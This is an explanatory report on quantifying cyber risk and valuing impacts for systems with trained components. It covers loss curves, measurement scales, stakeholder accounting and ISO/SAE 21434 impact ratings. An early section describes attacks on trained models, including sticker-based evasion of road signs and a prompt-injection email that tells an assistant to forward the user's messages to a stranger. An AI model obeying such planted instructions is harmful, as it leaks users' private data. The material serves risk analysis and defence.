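# Impact scales and loss valuation in cyber risk models for learning-enabled systems

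## What a cyber risk model for a learning-enabled system calculates

A cyber risk model estimates how much harm attacks on a computer system will do over some period, usually a year. It combines estimates of how often attacks succeed and how bad the results are when they do. The organisation that runs the system (the operator) usually commissions the model and uses the result to decide which protections are worth their price.

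A learning-enabled system has at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) uses the term for any system with embedded machine-learning components. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) studies an unmanned aircraft that taxies by itself and uses a trained component as one of its sensors. The rest of such an aircraft is conventionally engineered. Analysing the risk of a learning-enabled system therefore involves two kinds of model, the trained model inside the system and the risk model that an analyst builds around the whole.

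### Four attacks on trained models

A learning-enabled system can suffer any ordinary cyberattack, such as password theft. Training also makes other attacks possible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues them.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the trained model's input at run time. For example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision model mistake it for a different sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data. Attackers once submitted many near-identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, and its classifier began to mislabel that family.

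Extraction means copying a model, for instance by sending a cloud company's model thousands of queries and building an imitation from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since a thief with a good copy can practise an evasion attack on it in private. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will process. For example, an attacker could send an email that includes instructions for the recipient's automated assistant to forward the recipient's messages to a stranger.

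### Risk as a set of scenarios

Most quantitative work on risk goes back to *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which breaks a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers for each scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of the scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the set of all triplets. In cyber risk work, the scenario ends in a damage scenario, which describes the harm that follows if an attack succeeds, such as a collision after a car misreads a sign. The impact is the size of that harm, regardless of its likelihood. An impact scale is the rule that turns the harm into a level such as "major" or a number such as an amount in euros.

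Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence and prefer "probability and consequence". A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10 million and the certain loss of €10,000 have the same product, but few operators would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick also add a last row to the table for scenarios that nobody has thought of. An analyst can estimate a probability for that row, starting from the fact that none of those scenarios has happened yet. Leaving the row out amounts to setting its probability at zero, even though researchers keep publishing new attacks on trained models.

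An analyst could fill in such a table by asking colleagues for their opinions, and a qualitative assessment may only describe one risk as small and another as bigger, as Paté-Cornell (2025) notes. In a model-based assessment, the analyst writes down the attack steps, the structure of the system and the consequences, and a computer calculates what follows. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, do this with an attack graph, which maps how an intruder can move from one foothold to the next. They list 15 parts of a typical machine-learning pipeline and the kinds of access an attacker might have to them. The structure matters because older tools treat all overwritten files much the same. If the file holds training data, the attacker can influence the trained model's decisions and cause damage well beyond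 the computer that stored it. Even here, the severity score for each attack rests on the judgement of security experts, and computing the attack paths does not determine how to value the resulting harm.

Attackers also choose their targets, and *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) models that choice. Its example is a document-management firm with 60 staff. A competitor might flood the firm's website with traffic to win over its customers. The firm does not know exactly what the competitor wants or believes, so the model draws many possible versions of the competitor at random and works out the best move for each. The probability of an attack is the share of versions in which that attack is the best move. Frequency and impact are not fully separate here, because the competitor is more tempted by an attack that would drive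 away more customers.

### One example worked through

Suppose a freight company has a yard where a camera and a trained model read the codes on containers and send each container to a bay. Thieves doctor the codes so that the model misreads them and sends goods to a bay where an accomplice is waiting. (The figures are invented.) The thieves try four times a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a success costs the company €200,000 on average. The expected annual loss, which is the average over all outcomes weighted by probability, is

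4 × 0.05 × €200,000 = €40,000 a year.

There is no loss in 81.5% of years (0.95⁴), and the other years each cost far more than €40,000.

How much more depends on how widely individual losses vary around the €200,000 average. Suppose the thefts cost €20,000 a day until staff notice. In nine out of ten successful attacks, staff notice after five days, and the loss is €100,000. In the tenth, they take 55 days, and the loss is €1.1 million. The average is still €200,000, so the expected annual loss is still €40,000.

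Monte Carlo simulation shows the difference. The computer simulates one year by drawing a random number for each of the four attempts to decide whether it succeeds, drawing another for each success to decide whether discovery is quick or slow, and adding up the losses. It repeats this for, say, 100,000 years and sorts the totals. This example is small enough to solve exactly, but a real risk model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, and simulation handles them the same way. Simulation is least reliable for rare events. Years that cost more than €2 million occur only about 15 times in 100,000, and a second run could easily give 11 or 19.

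The analyst can use the sorted totals to draw a loss exceedance curve, a graph of the probability that a year's loss exceeds each amount. Kaplan and Garrick call it the risk curve. The table gives points on the curve and some summary figures for two versions of the yard.

| | Every success costs €200,000 | Nine in ten cost €100,000, one in ten €1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | €40,000 | €40,000 |
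| Chance of any loss in a year | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Chance of losing over €500,000 | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| Chance of losing over €1 million | 0 | 2.0% |
| Chance of losing over €2 million | 0 | 0.015% |
| Value at risk, 95% | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | €258,000 | €529,000 |

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a year will not exceed with a stated probability, here 95%. In the right-hand column, 96.9% of years cost €100,000 or less, so the VaR is €100,000. By this measure, the yard with the occasional €1.1 million theft looks safer than the other, because VaR marks where the worst years begin but does not measure how bad they get.

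Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the cases worse than the VaR, and it ranks the two yards in the opposite order. The definition needs some care when many simulated years have exactly the same loss. Of 100,000 simulated years in the right-hand column, about 3,100 cost more than €100,000, and they average €788,000. The worst 5% is 5,000 years, so the analyst adds about 1,900 that cost exactly €100,000, and the average falls to €529,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the theory for such distributions, which models built from a list of scenarios produce. Anyone checking an analyst's CVaR should ask which of the two averages it is.

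The calculations so far assume that the chance of success is known to be 5%. If it is instead either 1% or 9%, and the company has no idea which, the average is still 5%. But the expected annual loss is €8,000 in one case and €72,000 in the other, and the chance of any loss in a year is 3.9% or 31.4%. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick hold that a single curve is not enough, and that a full statement of risk needs a family of curves, each marked with how confident the analyst is in it.

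### What arithmetic a scale allows

These calculations work because amounts in euros can be added and multiplied. Many impact scales do not use euros. Carmakers, for example, rate harm in a few levels from negligible to severe.

The usual vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales in the 1940s by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they record. Hand (1996) explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, so a statistic is sound only if its meaning stays the same when the unit changes.

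An ordinal scale ranks harms without saying how much worse one is than another, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. Suppose two sites each have three incidents, graded from 1 to 4. The north site's grades are 1, 1 and 4, and the south site's are 2, 2 and 3. The averages are 2.0 and 2.3, so the south looks worse. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 4, the order is unchanged, but the north's average rises to 4.0 and the north looks worse. The medians remain 1 for the north and 2 for the south. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* accordingly lists medians and percentiles for ordinal scales and allows the arithmetic mean only from the interval scale upwards.

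On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. Temperatures in Celsius can be averaged, for example, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as euros or deaths, has a true zero, so sums and multiples are meaningful. Expected annual loss needs a ratio scale because it multiplies a loss by a number of events per year. If an analyst moved the zero of an impact score so that every harm gained 10 points, the annual total would rise by 50 for a scenario with five successful attacks a year but by only 10 for a scenario with one. The ranking of the two scenarios could then change even though the harms had not.

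Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that users of Stevens's scheme ignore both its early critics' objections and decades of progress in data analysis. An analyst can use the renumbering test without taking a side in this dispute. If renumbering the grades without changing their meaning reverses a conclusion, that conclusion depended on the choice of numbers. The danger of drawing such conclusions is greatest in what Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call semi-quantitative estimation. This method attaches numbers to grades that began as words, and people may multiply those numbers because they look like quantities.

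### Why impact is hard to judge for these systems

Copies of a trained model share the same flaws. Suppose the freight company has ten yards. If each yard faces its own four attempts a year, with independent outcomes and a loss of €200,000 per success, the total expected annual loss is €400,000, and losses reach €2 million or more in about one year in 48,000. If all ten yards run the same trained model and an attempt that succeeds at one yard succeeds at all ten, the expected annual loss is still €400,000, but losses reach €2 million or more in 18.5% of years.

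Perfect sharing is the extreme case, since lighting and camera angles differ from yard to yard, but there is good reason to expect a lot of sharing. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who build a substitute model, develop an attack on it and then use that attack successfully on a different target. If attacks carry over between different models, they should carry over at least as easily between identical copies.

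Wrong outputs can also go unnoticed. Routine monitoring detects poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy, but it can miss targeted poisoning, which changes the output for only a few inputs. Prompt injection can skew a summary without giving the reader any reason to suspect it. The loss per successful attack then depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. In the freight example, the thefts discovered late account for the whole upper end of the curve. If staff found those thefts after ten days instead of 55, the expected annual loss would drop from €40,000 to €22,000, even with the same number of successful attacks.

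Impact also depends on the whole system and its setting, so an analyst cannot assess it from the trained model alone. A doctored image that hides a pedestrian from a vision model causes a miscount if the model is counting shoppers, but may kill someone if the model tells a car when to brake. Bitton and colleagues criticise the standard toolkits for testing trained models because the toolkits measure how easily an attack fools the model and ignore the deployment around it. One use Asaadi and colleagues have in mind for their measures is a taxiing aircraft that switches to a backup when confidence in its trained sensor drops. This aircraft may come to no harm from an error that would wreck one without the backup.

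When the possible results include deaths, the consequence xᵢ is no longer a single number. Kaplan and Garrick treat loss of life and loss of property as separate dimensions, so the curve becomes a surface. Its height at any point is the probability that deaths and damage in euros both exceed their values at that point. Deaths and euros each have a true zero, but adding them requires a trade-off weight, which is the amount of one harm that counts as equal to one unit of the other. The best-known source of such weights is the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death.

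## Deciding whose losses count and listing them

An attack on a driverless car can injure a pedestrian, cost the car's owner money and leave a hospital with a bill. The analyst has to decide which of these losses to count as impact before grading or pricing any of them. Two analysts who decide differently can reach very different figures for the same attack without either making a mistake.

### Road users or the operator

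The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), focuses on losses to road users. It defines a damage scenario as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user". Road users include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain that analysts rate the consequences for road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and may add others if they can justify them. Damage to a carmaker's reputation therefore does not count unless the analyst adds a category for it.

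The mention of vehicle owners matters for hire fleets because a company that owns the cars it rents out may be a road user, if the "person who uses a road" in the definition can be a company. Its repair bills could then count alongside a pedestrian's injury, while the software supplier's losses would not.

Company risk models start from the organisation's own losses. The best known is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which combines the frequency of threats, the system's vulnerability and the size of the loss. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes it as the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style calculation to cyber risk. Goyal, Sanna and Tucker (2025), in *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management*, present it as a way to align security work with business priorities. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Scenario Taxonomy* (2025) covers attacks on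 trained models, including evasion, poisoning and prompt injection. Most of the losses it lists would appear in a company's accounts, such as business interruption, fraud, extortion and ruined hardware.

Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity*, argue that organisations take risks in pursuit of gain, so they should measure a business risk by its effect on the business or on that gain. This works well when the firm that hopes to gain also bears the loss, but badly when the loss falls on someone with no share in the gain, such as a pedestrian hit by a car that the firm profits from.

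An operator can also make other people's safety one of its own objectives. In *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014), the defender mainly aims to minimise casualties, with keeping costs down as a further, separately weighted aim. The attacker wants to cost the defender money and is indifferent to victims. In *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) model a fleet of driverless hire cars whose owner counts financial loss, equipment damage and downtime, but not deaths. Deaths enter the model only because they bring a terrorist group notoriety.

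An analyst can also assess losses separately for each party. *Identifying and Quantifying Trade-offs in Multi-Stakeholder Risk Evaluation* (2022) does this for the impact assessments that EU privacy law requires. Each threat gets one set of scores for the person the data describes and another for the organisation that controls the data. Whichever approach an organisation takes, it should decide once whose losses count and write the decision down. The software firm itemis warns that two analyses with different lists of stakeholders can each look consistent, so nobody notices the difference.

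### One injury in four sets of accounts

Suppose an attacker puts up a printed pattern near a crossing, and the perception software of a driverless hire car fails to detect a pedestrian. The car hits the pedestrian, who survives with a broken leg and a lasting head injury. The table gives invented figures in thousands of euros. Positive numbers are losses and negative numbers are receipts.

| | Operator | Injured person | Insurer | Rest of the public | Everyone |
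|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and lasting disability | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Lost earnings and care at home | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Hospital and emergency services | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Car repair, investigation, software fix | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Settlement of 100, mostly insured | 20 | −100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine | 25 | 0 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
| Profit lost to a rival | 35 | 0 | 0 | −35 | 0 |
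| **Total** | **120** | **80** | **80** | **10** | **290** |

The €150,000 for pain and disability is a placeholder, because pricing an injury is a separate problem. As another simplification, the rival firm, which belongs to "the rest of the public", earns exactly the profit the operator loses.

The first four rows are harms, where something such as health, working time or car parts is lost. The last three are transfers, which move money from one party to another and add up to zero. The pedestrian suffers €180,000 of harm and still bears €80,000 of it after the settlement.

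The operator decides how well to protect the software but bears only €120,000 of the €290,000. The remaining €170,000 is an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. The insurer's share is a borderline case, because the insurer may recover some of it by raising the operator's premium. But this kind of fleet is new and has few past claims, so the premium may take years to reflect how well this operator protects its cars.

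External costs can change which protections an operator buys. Say the operator expects one such injury every ten years, and a better defence would halve that rate. The defence would save the operator 0.05 × €120,000 = €6,000 a year and everyone together 0.05 × €290,000 = €14,500. If it costs €10,000 a year, buying it would benefit society overall but lose the operator money.

CONCORDIA's *Roadmap for Economics* (2021), from an EU research project on cybersecurity, links system failures to organisations that do not assess the full costs of a failure, especially small firms and start-ups with tight budgets. Better assessment would help a firm that underestimates its own losses, but it would not change the decision in the example, where the operator has its figures right and still has no financial reason to buy the defence. CISSM's *An Effects-Centric Approach to Cybersecurity Risk* (2019) includes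 among its policy questions which security decisions should be purely private and whether governments should encourage or require some of them. A model that contains only the operator's losses cannot help a government answer these questions, because it leaves out the losses to others that would justify intervention.

### How an injury becomes a company cost

A company model counts the injury only through what it costs the company. In the table, the pedestrian's broken leg and head injury appear in the operator's accounts as a share of a settlement, a fine and some lost customers. None of these amounts measures how badly the pedestrian is hurt. The settlement depends on what the pedestrian can prove and on the insurance contract, the fine depends on which rule the operator broke, and the loss of customers depends largely on publicity.

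The company's figure can therefore be far lower than the harm. An attacker can peel a printed pattern off a lamp post before anyone investigates. If nobody connects the collision with the software, the operator may pay only for a new bumper and headlight, say €10,000, while the pedestrian bears the full €180,000.

The operator's loss can also be far higher. Suppose a video of the collision spreads and the regulator suspends the whole fleet for 30 days. With 200 cars that each earn €100 a day, the suspension costs the operator €600,000. Its total loss rises to €720,000, four times the harm to the pedestrian, even though the injury is the same in both cases.

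The operator needs these figures to decide how much cash or insurance to hold, but they are a poor guide to which attacks hurt people most. In the operator's accounts, a data leak that costs €150,000 in legal fees and letters to customers is a bigger loss than the collision in the table, even if nobody misuses the data.

### The tree of cybersecurity objectives

Once the analyst has chosen the parties, the next job is to list the ways they can lose. Security specialists have traditionally worked from three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. These describe what an attack does to data, and the analyst still has to work out who suffers as a result. Couce-Vieira, Rios Insua and Kosgodagan (2020), in *Assessing and Forecasting Cybersecurity Impacts*, proposed a broader set of objectives for organisations to protect. Camacho and colleagues lay them out as a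 tree with two kinds of branch:

| Measured in money | Not directly measured in money |
|---|---|
| Operational costs | Deaths |
| Reduced income | Physical and mental injuries |
| Cybersecurity costs | Injuries to personal rights |
| Economic damage to individuals | Reputation |
| Other costs, such as penalties for breaking rules | Environmental damage |

The tree can include the losses of several parties. In the collision, the repair bill is an operational cost, the lost customers are reduced income, and the pedestrian's lost wages are economic damage to an individual. The head injury belongs on the right-hand side. The tree also covers harm to other organisations, such as the hospital's bill. An analyst who wants to count only the operator's losses can leave some branches empty, and readers can see which ones.

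Harms on the right can still be measured. Deaths are easy to count, and the reference list of *Assessing and Forecasting Cybersecurity Impacts* includes a World Health Organization manual for measuring disability and a United Nations index of human rights. Damage to reputation is harder to measure because it has no natural unit.

Camacho and colleagues require the tree to meet six standard criteria for such lists: it should be comprehensive, measurable, non-overlapping, relevant, unambiguous and understandable. A list for driverless cars that leaves out injuries is not comprehensive. "Downtime" is ambiguous until the analyst specifies whether ten cars idle for one hour count as one hour or ten. Environmental damage may be irrelevant to a camera that reads container codes but not to software that controls a chemical plant.

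The requirements can conflict. For example, adding reputational damage makes a list of losses more comprehensive, but this damage is hard to measure and overlaps with reduced income, since customers who lose trust in a company often stop buying from it.

Corona-Fraga and colleagues describe another list, published in 2018 by Agrafiotis and co-authors, with five headings: physical or digital, economic, psychological, reputational, and social. Psychological harm has its own heading, whereas the tree groups mental injuries with physical ones. But physical and digital harm share a heading, so the analyst still has to separate injuries to people from damage to equipment. For a system that can injure people, the tree is the safer starting point because deaths and injuries each have their own branch.

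### Fitting AI harms onto the tree

The tree dates from 2020 and covers cyberattacks in general. Later guidance on AI uses its own terms. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a trustworthy system as one that is accurate and reliable, does not endanger people, withstands and recovers from attacks, protects privacy and treats people fairly. People can also find out how it works and why it gave a particular output, and someone is accountable for the results. Camacho and colleagues asked whether these features require new branches and concluded that the existing tree, with adjustments, can cover the harms that follow when a feature fails.

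| Feature of a trustworthy system | Where its failure appears on the tree |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Operational and other costs, reduced income, reputation, cost of managing AI risk |
| Safety | Deaths and injuries; indirectly, economic damage to people and organisations |
| Control of bias | Reputation, penalties |
| Diversity, freedom from discrimination | Personal rights, economic damage to individuals, health; also the organisation's reputation and costs |
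| Security, resilience | Cost of managing risk, because these count as protections |
| Transparency, accountability, human oversight | Reputation, penalties |
| Explainability, interpretability | Much the same as for accuracy |
| Privacy | Personal rights, penalties |

This approach is reasonable because most of the NIST features are properties of a system, while the branches of the tree are harms. Low accuracy causes harm only when the system acts on a wrong output, and the resulting collision, delay or bill already has a branch. A separate branch for accuracy would count the same harm twice.

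But several rows of the mapping lead only to losses for the organisation. Suppose an attacker poisons a bank's lending model so that it refuses applicants from one district, and the bank cannot explain the refusals. An analyst who files this under bias or explainability would record damage to the bank's reputation, penalties and some extra costs. If nobody discovers the attack, most of these losses are zero, yet the applicants have still lost their loans and any real chance to contest the decision. Filing the same attack under discrimination would add the losses to the applicants' rights and finances. The tree already has branches for these losses, but an analyst who follows the mapping row by row may not use them.

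Harms to society as a whole are harder to place. Camacho and colleagues treat damage to critical infrastructure as a large-scale impact on other organisations, which seems reasonable. The NIST framework also mentions effects on democratic participation. If attackers tamper with a news recommendation model and this changes an election result, the nearest branch is personal rights. Counting only the misled voters would miss part of the harm, because everyone else has lost a fair election too.

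### Counting each loss once

Double counting means entering the same loss twice under different names. An analyst estimating the loss to everyone might add the €100,000 settlement to the pedestrian's €180,000 harm, because both are real and appear in somebody's records. The total of €280,000 is too high, since the settlement only shifts part of the €180,000 harm from the pedestrian to the operator and its insurer. Adding every positive number in the collision table and omitting the receipts gives €450,000 instead of €290,000.

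To avoid this, the analyst can draw a line around the parties whose losses count, enter each harm inside the line, and enter a transfer only if it crosses the line. With only the operator inside, the harm is the €40,000 for repairs and investigation. The fine, the lost profit and the operator's share of the settlement all cross the line and bring the total to €120,000. With everyone inside, no transfer crosses and the total is €290,000. With the operator and the pedestrian inside, the harms come to €220,000, the fine and lost profit add €60,000, and the insurer's payment subtracts €80,000, so the total is €200,000.

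The same payment can therefore count as a loss in one analysis and cancel out in another. Abouelnaga and Jakobs consider an attack that sends drivers false speed limits. They rate the financial harm as moderate because drivers may get minor speeding fines. That is correct for an analysis of road users, who pay the fines. In an analysis of the whole public, the fines cancel out because the treasury receives them, leaving the harm from any accidents and the drivers' loss of confidence in the system.

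Some double counting involves no transfer between the parties. If an analyst has already entered the sales that a company loses after bad publicity, a further sum for reputation should cover only other effects, such as difficulty in hiring. An operator that enters its yearly insurance premium as a cost should enter only the uninsured part of each loss, or it will count the insured part twice. The value of an injury can also overlap with other entries. If it comes from a survey of what people would pay to avoid the injury and everything that follows from it, their answers may already include lost earnings, so the analyst should check the survey's questions before adding the €30,000 in the second row of the table.

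## Rating impacts on a scale of levels

After listing the losses, many analysts grade each one in words before anyone tries to price it. In the car industry they usually follow ISO/SAE 21434, under which they rate every damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

### What the levels mean

The standard fixes the four levels, and an annex adds example wording for each, which companies may replace with their own. In shortened form it runs:

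| Level | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Death, or life-threatening injury with survival uncertain (S3) | Catastrophic loss that the road user might not overcome | Loss or impairment of a core vehicle function | Highly sensitive data, easy to link to a person |
| Major | Severe or life-threatening injury, survival probable (S2) | Substantial loss that the road user can overcome | Loss or impairment of an important function | Highly sensitive data that is hard to link, or sensitive data that is easy to link |
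| Moderate | Light or moderate injury (S1) | Inconvenient loss, overcome with limited resources | Partial degradation of a function | Sensitive data that is hard to link, or other data that is easy to link |
| Negligible | No injury (S0) | No effect, or a trivial one | No impairment that anyone would notice | Data that is neither sensitive nor easy to link |

The codes S0 to S3 are the injury classes of ISO 26262, the industry's standard for harm from malfunctions rather than attacks. ISO 26262 links them to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximum). Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues, in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, apply this link as probability thresholds. A crash is S1 if the chance of any injury exceeds 10%, S2 if the chance of an injury of grade 3 or worse does, and S3 if the chance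 of an injury of grade 5 or worse does.

A crash can be rated "severe" even if most people in it would survive, because the level describes a kind of crash and already includes the chance of injury in such a crash. An analyst who rates a crash as severe and then lowers its likelihood because most occupants would survive counts their survival twice.

The other three columns have nothing comparable to fix their levels. A €3,000 bill can be an inconvenience to one car owner and a catastrophe to another. Abouelnaga and Jakobs complain that the standard doesn't define exactly what its values mean. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci note in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* that the standard also sets no thresholds for action, so two companies can find the same risk in the same type of part and treat it differently. They would like guidelines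 for each area of the vehicle, such as the chassis or the powertrain.

### The example matrix

The other half of the assessment is attack feasibility, or how easily an attacker could carry out the attack. In the most detailed of the standard's three example methods, the analyst gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attack needs, and for the attacker's window of opportunity. A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

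A matrix then turns impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). This is the standard's example, as Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce it:

| Attack feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
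| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Companies may use a different matrix or a formula, but either way the result is a rank and cannot be used to calculate an expected annual loss. Feasibility also doesn't measure how often attacks happen, since an attack can be easy without anyone attempting it.

Feasibility can also vary more than impact. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) rate an attack that uses electromagnetic pulses to make a chip skip a security check. Under the points system, its feasibility can fall at any of the four levels, depending on whether someone has already published the technique and whether the attacker owns the car. If the impact is major, the risk value therefore ranges from 1 to 4.

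Even the points scale exists in more than one version. Unger and colleagues assign 4 points to an attack that takes up to a month and 17 to one that takes up to six. Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*, assign 4 points to attacks that take up to three months. A two-month attack therefore scores 13 points higher in the first version, which can be enough to lower its feasibility rating from high to very low.

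### The headlight example

The standard includes a worked example about headlights. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) rates this example using a draft of the standard. In one damage scenario, the attacker breaks into the navigation unit through the car's mobile connection and sends a false command over the internal network that turns the headlights off during a night drive. In the other, the attacker floods the network with high-priority messages, so the driver's command to switch the lights on never arrives.

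| | Lights go out while driving | Lights will not switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Major | Moderate |
| Financial | Negligible | Negligible |
| Operational | Major | Major |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible |
| Attack feasibility | High | Medium |
| Risk value, from safety alone | 4 | 2 |

Dantas and colleagues rate the safety impact as major in the left-hand column because an accident might happen at night, but only moderate in the right-hand column because they assume a morning drive. They rate the operational impact as major in both columns because the driver has to take the car to a mechanic.

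A second rater could object to most of this. "An accident might happen" does not distinguish a moderate impact from a major or severe one, because the level depends on the speed. Jayaratne and colleagues work out thresholds for the sudden change in a car's speed during a crash. In a frontal crash, the impact is moderate from 21 km/h, major from 47 km/h and severe from 68 km/h. If a car leaves an unlit bend at 80 km/h and stops dead against a tree, the impact is well above the severe threshold and the risk value is 5. At 40 km/h, the same crash is moderate and the risk value is 3.

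The assumption of a morning drive matters as much. If dusk falls halfway through a journey and the lights will not come on, the rater might choose major, which would raise the value in the right-hand column from 2 to 3. Using the operational rating instead of the safety one also raises it to 3. Some analysts take the highest of the four ratings, as *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) does.

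The financial rating looks too low, because a trip to the mechanic usually costs money. It is odd to count the trip as a major operational harm while treating its cost as nothing.

The feasibility rating is also near a cutoff. On the published standard's scale, the attack that turns the lights off needs an expert (6 points), up to a month (4) and restricted information (3), with unlimited opportunity and standard equipment (0 each). The total is 13, the maximum for a high feasibility rating. A rater who judged the opportunity "easy" rather than unlimited would add one point, and the risk value would fall from 4 to 3.

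*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents a software tool that rates impacts automatically, on the grounds that this needs only a high-level understanding of the threat and of how people use the system. How people use the system includes the road, the speed and the time of day, which changed the ratings above, so rating the loss of headlights requires these details even though it doesn't require a wiring diagram.

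### A doctored stop sign

An attack on a perception model gives raters more to disagree about. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign where a side road meets a main road. The model in a driverless car classifies the sign as a speed limit sign, and the car drives out without stopping. Two invented raters fill in the worksheet for the damage scenario "vehicle fails to stop at junction".

| | Rater A | Rater B |
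|---|---|---|
| Safety | Moderate: crossing traffic is slow and has time to brake | Severe: a fast car hits the passenger's door |
| Financial | Negligible: the insurer pays | Major: the owner loses the car and the income from it |
| Operational | Negligible: nothing on the car is broken | Severe: reading the road is a core function |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible |

Both raters can defend every entry with the standard's example wording. For safety, the remedy is to write the crash into the scenario. Say the car enters the main road at 40 km/h, and a car of the same weight travelling at 80 km/h runs into its side. If the two cars move off together after the impact, as Jayaratne and colleagues assume, each one's speed changes by half their relative speed:

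½ × √(40² + 80²) = 44.7 km/h.

For the people in the car that hits head-on, this is a moderate impact, just below the 47 km/h threshold for major. If that car had been travelling at 90 km/h, its change in speed would have been 49.2 km/h and the impact major. The study has no thresholds for side impacts, but it notes that a blow on the occupant's own side does more harm than a frontal one at the same change in speed. The rating for the passengers in the driverless car should therefore be at least as high. If the raters still disagree, it will be about traffic speeds on a particular road, which they can measure.

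The scenario should also specify whether anyone can take over. EVITA, a European research project on in-car networks, rated this separately. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe its scale as having four steps, from accidents an average person could avoid to accidents nobody could. If nobody is at the wheel, the stop-sign scenario belongs at the top of that scale unless an independent system can brake the car.

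The descriptors have a gap in the operational row. "Loss or impairment of a function" suits equipment that stops working, but here the camera, the model and the brakes all run normally, and the model gives a wrong output for one input. A company could add a descriptor such as "the function gives a wrong output, without warning, in conditions it was built for", and rate it severe wherever the output controls steering or braking.

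In the financial row, the company could define the levels by amounts of money and specify whether those amounts are before or after insurance. Rater A considered the owner's loss after insurance, while rater B considered the loss before insurance.

Feasibility ratings can vary too. Suppose the sticker attack needs an expert (6 points), up to a month's work (4), restricted information about the model (3), easy access to the sign (1) and standard equipment (0). The total of 14 gives a medium feasibility rating. If the attacker can practise on a publicly available model instead, the 3 points for information no longer apply, so the total falls to 11 and the rating becomes high.

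A simpler example method in the standard is based only on the attacker's access, and Breier and Hou point out that it gives every physical attack a very low rating. A rater who classes stickers as "physical" would therefore call this attack very hard, although the attacker never touches the car. If rater A uses that method and rater B uses the points, their risk values are 1 and 5, the two ends of the scale. Breier and Hou also mention earlier work on trained models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

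### Harm across many vehicles

The worksheet for the stop sign describes one car, but the stickers stay on the sign until somebody removes them, and every car running the same model may misread it. ISO/SAE 21434 treats cybersecurity "from the perspective of a single item", where an item is the equipment behind one function of a vehicle, such as braking. A single death already reaches the highest of the example safety levels, so a crash that kills one person and an attack that kills ten are both rated severe.

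EVITA's older scale makes some allowance for numbers. It has five levels, and harm to several vehicles raises the level by one:

| Level | Safety | Financial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | No loss |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | About €10 |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable; or level 1 in several vehicles | About €100; or level 1 in several vehicles |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries; or level 2 in several vehicles | About €1,000; or level 2 in several vehicles |
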